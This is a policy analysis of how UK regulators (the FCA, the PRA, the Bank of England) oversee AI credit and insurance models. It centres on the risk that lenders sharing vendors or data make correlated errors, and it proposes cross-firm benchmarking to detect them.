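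When AI acts for people, the question of who is responsible "becomes harder to answer", according to a director of the law firm TLT quoted in its *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026, left the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The FCA followed it in October with examples of good and poor practice. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026) complained that these shed little light on what the regulator expects.

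### Why ten good validations can miss one flaw

Suppose ten lenders buy the same credit score, and each has a validation team with a 90% chance of finding a particular flaw in it. If the teams work independently with different data, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is one in 10 billion. If they all run the same tests on the same vendor's data, they all find it or all miss it, so the chance that all ten miss it is 10%. Every lender could meet the PRA's expectations in both cases.

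Real validation teams would fall between these extremes, because each lender also has its own repayment records, though these may come from the same calm years. SS1/23 might make models a little more alike, since the PRA expects published research or, where appropriate, generally accepted industry practice to support a bank's choice of technique. The PRA's preference for challenger models has the opposite effect, provided banks build the challengers on different data.

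If one lender does find the flaw, the principles don't require it to warn the others. Banks have to tell the PRA about serious problems, but one bank might consider a flaw too small to report even though it would matter if ten banks had it. Banks also assess their model controls against SS1/23 every year, but the PRA doesn't expect them to send in the results unless it asks.

### Measures that could reach across firms

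The PRA could compare banks' model inventories to find vendors and data sources that recur. This would need no new principle, since banks already have to keep the inventories. But the inventories would have to be more reliable, because the PRA found inaccurate and missing information in them. The comparison would also miss a shared belief that did not come from a supplier, such as the optimism about US house prices before 2008.

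The critical third parties regime gives regulators direct powers over some suppliers. The Treasury decides which companies it covers, and the Bank, the PRA and the FCA oversee them. The first four are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight from 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

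This oversight covers only the resilience of the services that the companies provide to UK financial firms. If regulators oversaw the supplier, a coding fault that corrupted credit scores, like the one at Equifax, might count as a service failure, but a model that runs as its vendor intended and underestimates defaults probably wouldn't. The Bank of England report says that suppliers of data and AI models could become critical third parties in future, but warns that niche providers may be hard to identify. For example, a small company that sells scores to most car-loan lenders would be easy to overlook.

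Some firms at the late-2025 discussions suggested that the Bank could help the industry agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. Such standards could catch a flaw at the supplier, before any lender used the model. But they would miss any flaw their drafters hadn't thought of, and lenders might check a product less carefully once it had met them.

Capital requirements can help even if nobody finds the flaw. If the FPC made each of the ten invented lenders with identical errors hold enough capital to absorb a surprise loss of £300 million instead of £200 million, the chance that all ten exceed their limit would fall from 2.3% to about 0.13%. Together, the lenders would need £1 billion of extra capital for £100 billion of loans, which could make borrowing more expensive. Extra capital wouldn't help people whom every lender wrongly refuses, and lenders that aren't banks wouldn't have to hold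 it.

### The European and American approaches

Many countries, like the UK, rely on existing rules. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* that only a few financial authorities had issued AI-specific regulations, and that most still left firms to manage the risks from their suppliers. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has produced a framework to help its examiners assess advanced AI, including in credit decisions. The framework consists mostly of controls within a single bank, such as vendor risk management, testing and internal audit.

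The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which covers many industries. Crisanto and colleagues note that it classes credit and insurance underwriting as high-risk uses, although for insurance the Act lists only life and health cover for individuals. The Act places duties on the developer of a high-risk system as well as on the firm that uses it, so a vendor that sells one credit model to 20 banks has its own legal obligations. Under SS1/23, each of the 20 banks has to press the vendor for evidence separately. But the Act is meant mainly to protect people's safety and rights, and a model could comply with it while underestimating recession defaults at all 20 banks.

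## What have the authorities learned since, and is monitoring enough?

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee chose to monitor how firms use AI before deciding whether shared weaknesses needed new rules. Monitoring is difficult, according to the Bank's report, because firms use AI inside their own processes, so its effects may not show up quickly in the market data and measures of resilience that the committee normally follows.

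For lending and insurance, the committee planned to rely at first on the AI Survey that the Bank and the FCA run every two years, what supervisors learn from firms, and information from other authorities. It also expected help from the AI Consortium, a forum in which banks, insurers, technology companies and academics discuss AI with the two regulators. If the risks grew, it could add incident reporting, system-wide exercises, and reviews of one use of AI across many firms, such as AI models in various types of lending.

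The Bank and the FCA launched the Consortium in May 2025 and published a new AI Survey on 26 October 2026. There has been less visible progress on the additional tools. A review of AI in lending would be the most direct way to look for shared weaknesses, but *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a seven-page letter to MPs about the Bank's AI work, mentions neither such a review nor an incident-reporting scheme. A system-wide exercise on AI is still only a possibility.

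### What the 2026 survey found

According to DIGIT, 196 firms responded to the survey, but only 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents (systems that can take actions towards a goal). The regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a comprehensive assessment of the sector.

Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. About 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year.

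The 9% figure could understate how common automated lending is, because a boosted-tree model with a cut-off can approve loans without an agent. A lender could automate most of its credit decisions this way and still report no agents that approve customer outcomes.

The findings on outside suppliers are more relevant to shared flaws. Wraight reports that third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35% in 2024. Of the respondents, 77% said they had deep knowledge of systems they had built, and 24% said the same of systems they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The most common difficulty in governing AI, named by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk principles to vendors' models.

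These figures make it more plausible that a flaw in a bought model would go unnoticed. They don't show that many lenders buy the same credit model, because the systems rated important could be used for any task and could come from different vendors. Among cloud and computing providers, the three largest had 79% of the relationships reported in the survey, but two lenders can rent computers from the same company and still run unrelated credit models.

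Neither DIGIT nor Wraight gives figures for credit, underwriting or pricing. About 31% of systems were in operations and IT, and no other area had more than 11%. Even a breakdown by area would be hard to interpret, because the ten firms with the most systems had 43% of the total. The share of systems rated highly important fell from 16% to 7% even though the number of such systems rose, so the total number of systems more than doubled. Credit models could therefore make up a smaller share of all AI systems even if more lenders were using them.

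A better questionnaire could fill part of this gap by asking each lender to name its suppliers of credit scores, models and training data. But a survey couldn't show whether two lenders are wrong about the same borrowers, because firms can't report errors they haven't found.

### Has the Bank waited too long?

In a January 2026 report, Parliament's Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, criticised regulators' "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). It also asked the FCA to explain in detail, before the end of 2026, what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI. The good and poor practice that the FCA published in October is at most a partial response to that request.

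Mondaq's *The UK Treasury Committee disagrees with regulators approach to artificial intelligence* summarises the MPs' reasons. They feared that opaque automated decisions, fraud and exclusion would harm consumers, and that cyber attacks, reliance on a few suppliers and AI-driven market instability would threaten the financial system. Opaque decisions and exclusion are direct concerns in lending and insurance, but the stress tests the MPs proposed were meant for market shocks triggered by automated systems.

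In her reply of 1 April, Breeden rejected the "wait and see" label. She argued that existing rules are flexible and that the industry had welcomed this approach. She said the evidence suggested that firms hadn't yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that would create systemic risk. She expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and said the Bank would act when justified. She also said AI adoption was among the PRA's supervisory priorities for 2026, so supervisors would question firms about it.

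Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable. The Bank was already analysing how AI investment, development and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets, and planned to use the results in its wider stress testing. It was also working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents might buy or sell together. Further work would add AI scenarios to tests of firms' cyber defences and operations. None of this work, as she described it, tests whether lenders' credit models share an error.

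Her evidence about adoption concerns generative AI and agents, but lenders could share a serious flaw even if they used only boosted trees. Supervisors who wait for advanced AI to spread could miss such a flaw.

The cost of a delay depends on how many borrowers the flaw affects. Suppose ten lenders together make £30 billion of new loans a year, and a fifth of the money goes to borrowers who default at a rate of 12% in a recession, when every lender's model predicts 6%. If lenders lose half of the debt in each default, each year of lending adds £180 million to the losses they would suffer in a recession beyond what their models predict. After three years, if all the loans are still outstanding, those extra losses total £540 million, or £54 million per lender. The ten invented lenders described earlier could each absorb £200 million, so they could afford a few years of monitoring.

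If the same error affected every borrower, the total would be £2.7 billion, or £270 million per lender, and all ten lenders would exceed their limits. The Bank's position is therefore reasonable if the flaw is narrow but risky if it is broad, and data on how many firms have adopted AI don't show which is the case.

An ordinary stress test could miss either kind. In a typical test, the Bank describes a severe recession and each bank projects its losses, largely with its own models. If the models share a flaw, the projected losses will be too low at every bank, unless Bank staff challenge them. To test for this problem, the Bank could override the models by telling every lender to assume that defaults among heavily indebted borrowers are double the lender's own estimate. It could then ask each lender how much it would lose and how far it would cut lending. This wouldn't require a forecast of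 how AI will develop.

### What the AI Consortium has added

The Consortium has dealt more directly with the problem of shared errors than the survey has. Its members include large lenders such as Lloyds, Nationwide and HSBC, as well as insurers and technology companies. The views in its minutes are the members' own and don't indicate the regulators' future policy.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record a discussion in October 2025 about how AI could speed up the spread of trouble through financial markets. The working group on this subject warned that widespread use of the same or similar models could produce correlated errors at many institutions, even if the models came from different vendors.

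The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members raised the problem of vendors' updates, which can arrive at short notice and which firms can do little to control. If a vendor changed a credit score overnight, every client's validation could be out of date, and a lender can test an update only if it knows about it.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the June meeting contain the most useful observation for lending. They contrast a supplier outage, which can cause trouble within minutes, with correlated errors that build up gradually and may become apparent only "through cross-firm comparison". Members also suggested that firms voluntarily report some of their systems' outputs and that the industry standardise its reports of AI incidents. Incident reports would help with a fault like the one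 at Equifax in 2022, but would be less useful for a default estimate that nobody has yet recognised as wrong.

In April, Breeden said the Consortium's work on "edge cases", or unusually novel uses of AI, was relevant to credit risk assessment. By June, the group responsible for that work had decided not to focus on specific high-risk uses. It proposed a general procedure in which a firm identifies the type of failure, finds signals that reveal it, gathers just enough evidence to diagnose it, and applies controls prepared in advance. A lender could follow this procedure, but finding the signals is the hard part because the clearest one, a default, may be years away. The Consortium's final report was due later in 2026.

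### Where the authorities' attention has gone

In October 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were increasingly concerned about AI risks and were stepping up efforts to contain them. A week later, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI was among the options for the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise that tests how different kinds of firms would together respond to a single shock. Its sources said the Bank had not yet made a decision.

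The exercise then under way covers private markets, where companies raise money outside public exchanges, and is due to finish in 2027. It tests how a severe global downturn would affect the flow of credit to the economy. The scenario includes a fall in the valuations of AI companies and a setback to AI development. Claims Journal lists trading agents, cyber attacks and a possible bubble in AI shares as officials' main worries, and doesn't mention credit models.

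The Bank of England's latest full assessment, the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that advances in AI were deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". This is close to the 2025 concern about shared components, but the report's summary links it to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC also looked at AI agents in payments, trading and investment. Earlier in the year, the FPC had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

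Noonan (2026), in *Top UK Regulator Says Banks Are Trimming AI Risk as Alarm Grows*, reported that UK banks had begun to reduce their exposure to the AI sector because of fears of a severe correction. That should limit their losses if AI companies fail, but it does not address the separate risk of using flawed AI models to choose borrowers or price car loans.

One sensible reason for these priorities is that a cyber attack or a market crash can do serious damage within hours, while a credit flaw takes longer to build up. Firms share the concern about cyber attacks. In the 2026 survey, 57% of respondents rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be high or severe within one to three years. The November report also found that the UK banking system had been resilient, which gives banks some room to absorb credit losses.

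The authorities' work on lending and insurance mostly concerns individual firms or general standards. PRA supervisors can ask a bank about its credit models, and the PRA helps lead the AI work of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which develops guidance for national regulators. Neither activity compares the errors of competing firms.

### How supervisors could measure overlap

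A direct test would have every lender score the same borrowers. Supervisors would choose past borrowers whose later repayments are known, including some from a recession, and remove their names. Each lender would run its current model on the borrowers' records from the time they applied. Supervisors would then compare the estimates with the actual default rate in each group. The following invented results use the four groups of borrowers from the earlier boosted-tree example, and lender A uses the model from that example.

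| Borrower | Actual default rate in a recession | Lender A's estimate | Lender B's estimate | Lender C's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, light debts | 5% | 3.5% | 4% | 4% |
| No missed payment, heavy debts | 12% | 6% | 7% | 12.5% |
| Missed payment, light debts | 12% | 8.5% | 8% | 11% |
| Missed payment, heavy debts | 20% | 11% | 12% | 21% |

Lenders A and B are both far too optimistic about borrowers with heavy debts. Supervisors have to compare the models' errors, because if they looked only at the estimates, C would stand out as the unusual lender even though its model is the best of the three.

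Let e be a lender's estimate of a group's default rate minus the actual rate. One measure of overlap between lenders i and j is Σeᵢeⱼ / √(Σeᵢ² × Σeⱼ²), where each sum is over all the groups. It equals 1 if the two lenders' errors have the same direction and pattern, and is close to 0 if their errors are unrelated. The measure is above 0.99 for A and B. It is about −0.3 for C paired with either A or B, but with only four groups, a figure of that size could easily be due to chance. An ordinary correlation would first subtract each lender's average error, so it would leave out a mistake that all lenders make equally about every borrower.

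Supervisors also need to know how large the errors are. Two very accurate lenders could have an overlap of 1 because both are wrong by a hundredth of a percentage point, and that overlap wouldn't matter.

Regulators already compare some bank models. Under EU rules adopted in 2013, when the UK was still a member, banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements have to run those models regularly on a shared set of portfolios. That year, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. They ranked the borrowers in a similar order but disagreed about how likely each one was to default. The borrowers were governments, banks and companies, so the results may not carry over to personal loans.

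This precedent shows that many banks can score a common set of borrowers. But supervisors use benchmarking mainly to find banks whose estimates are unusually low compared with other banks' estimates, so a flaw that every bank shares would not stand out. The models covered by the exercise are used for capital requirements and may differ from those a bank uses to approve and price loans.

Finding suitable test borrowers would be harder than calculating the overlap. Records from the 2008 recession may lack newer data that current models need, such as current-account spending. The test would also reveal little about applicants whom every lender refused. If supervisors used the same borrowers every year, developers could adjust their models to do well on them.

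Invented borrowers would avoid the privacy problem and could include any data the models need. Supervisors couldn't measure the models' errors, because invented borrowers have no real repayment history, but they could change one detail at a time and see how each model's output changes. If eight out of ten models rated an applicant as safer when the debt figure was removed, supervisors would have found a likely shared bug without waiting for borrowers to default.

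A cheaper method would use the checks banks already make on their own models. Each lender could report its predicted and actual default rates for the same types of borrower every quarter, and the PRA could see whether the lenders' prediction errors occur together. This would work with any type of model and need no test file. In calm years, however, it could miss an error that appears only in a recession, and the PRA would need the FCA's help to include lenders that aren't banks.

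Insurance is easier to test because price-comparison websites already collect quotes from many insurers for the same driver. Quotes include expenses and profit margins, so supervisors would have to ask insurers for the expected claims behind each price. They could then compare those figures with actual claims.
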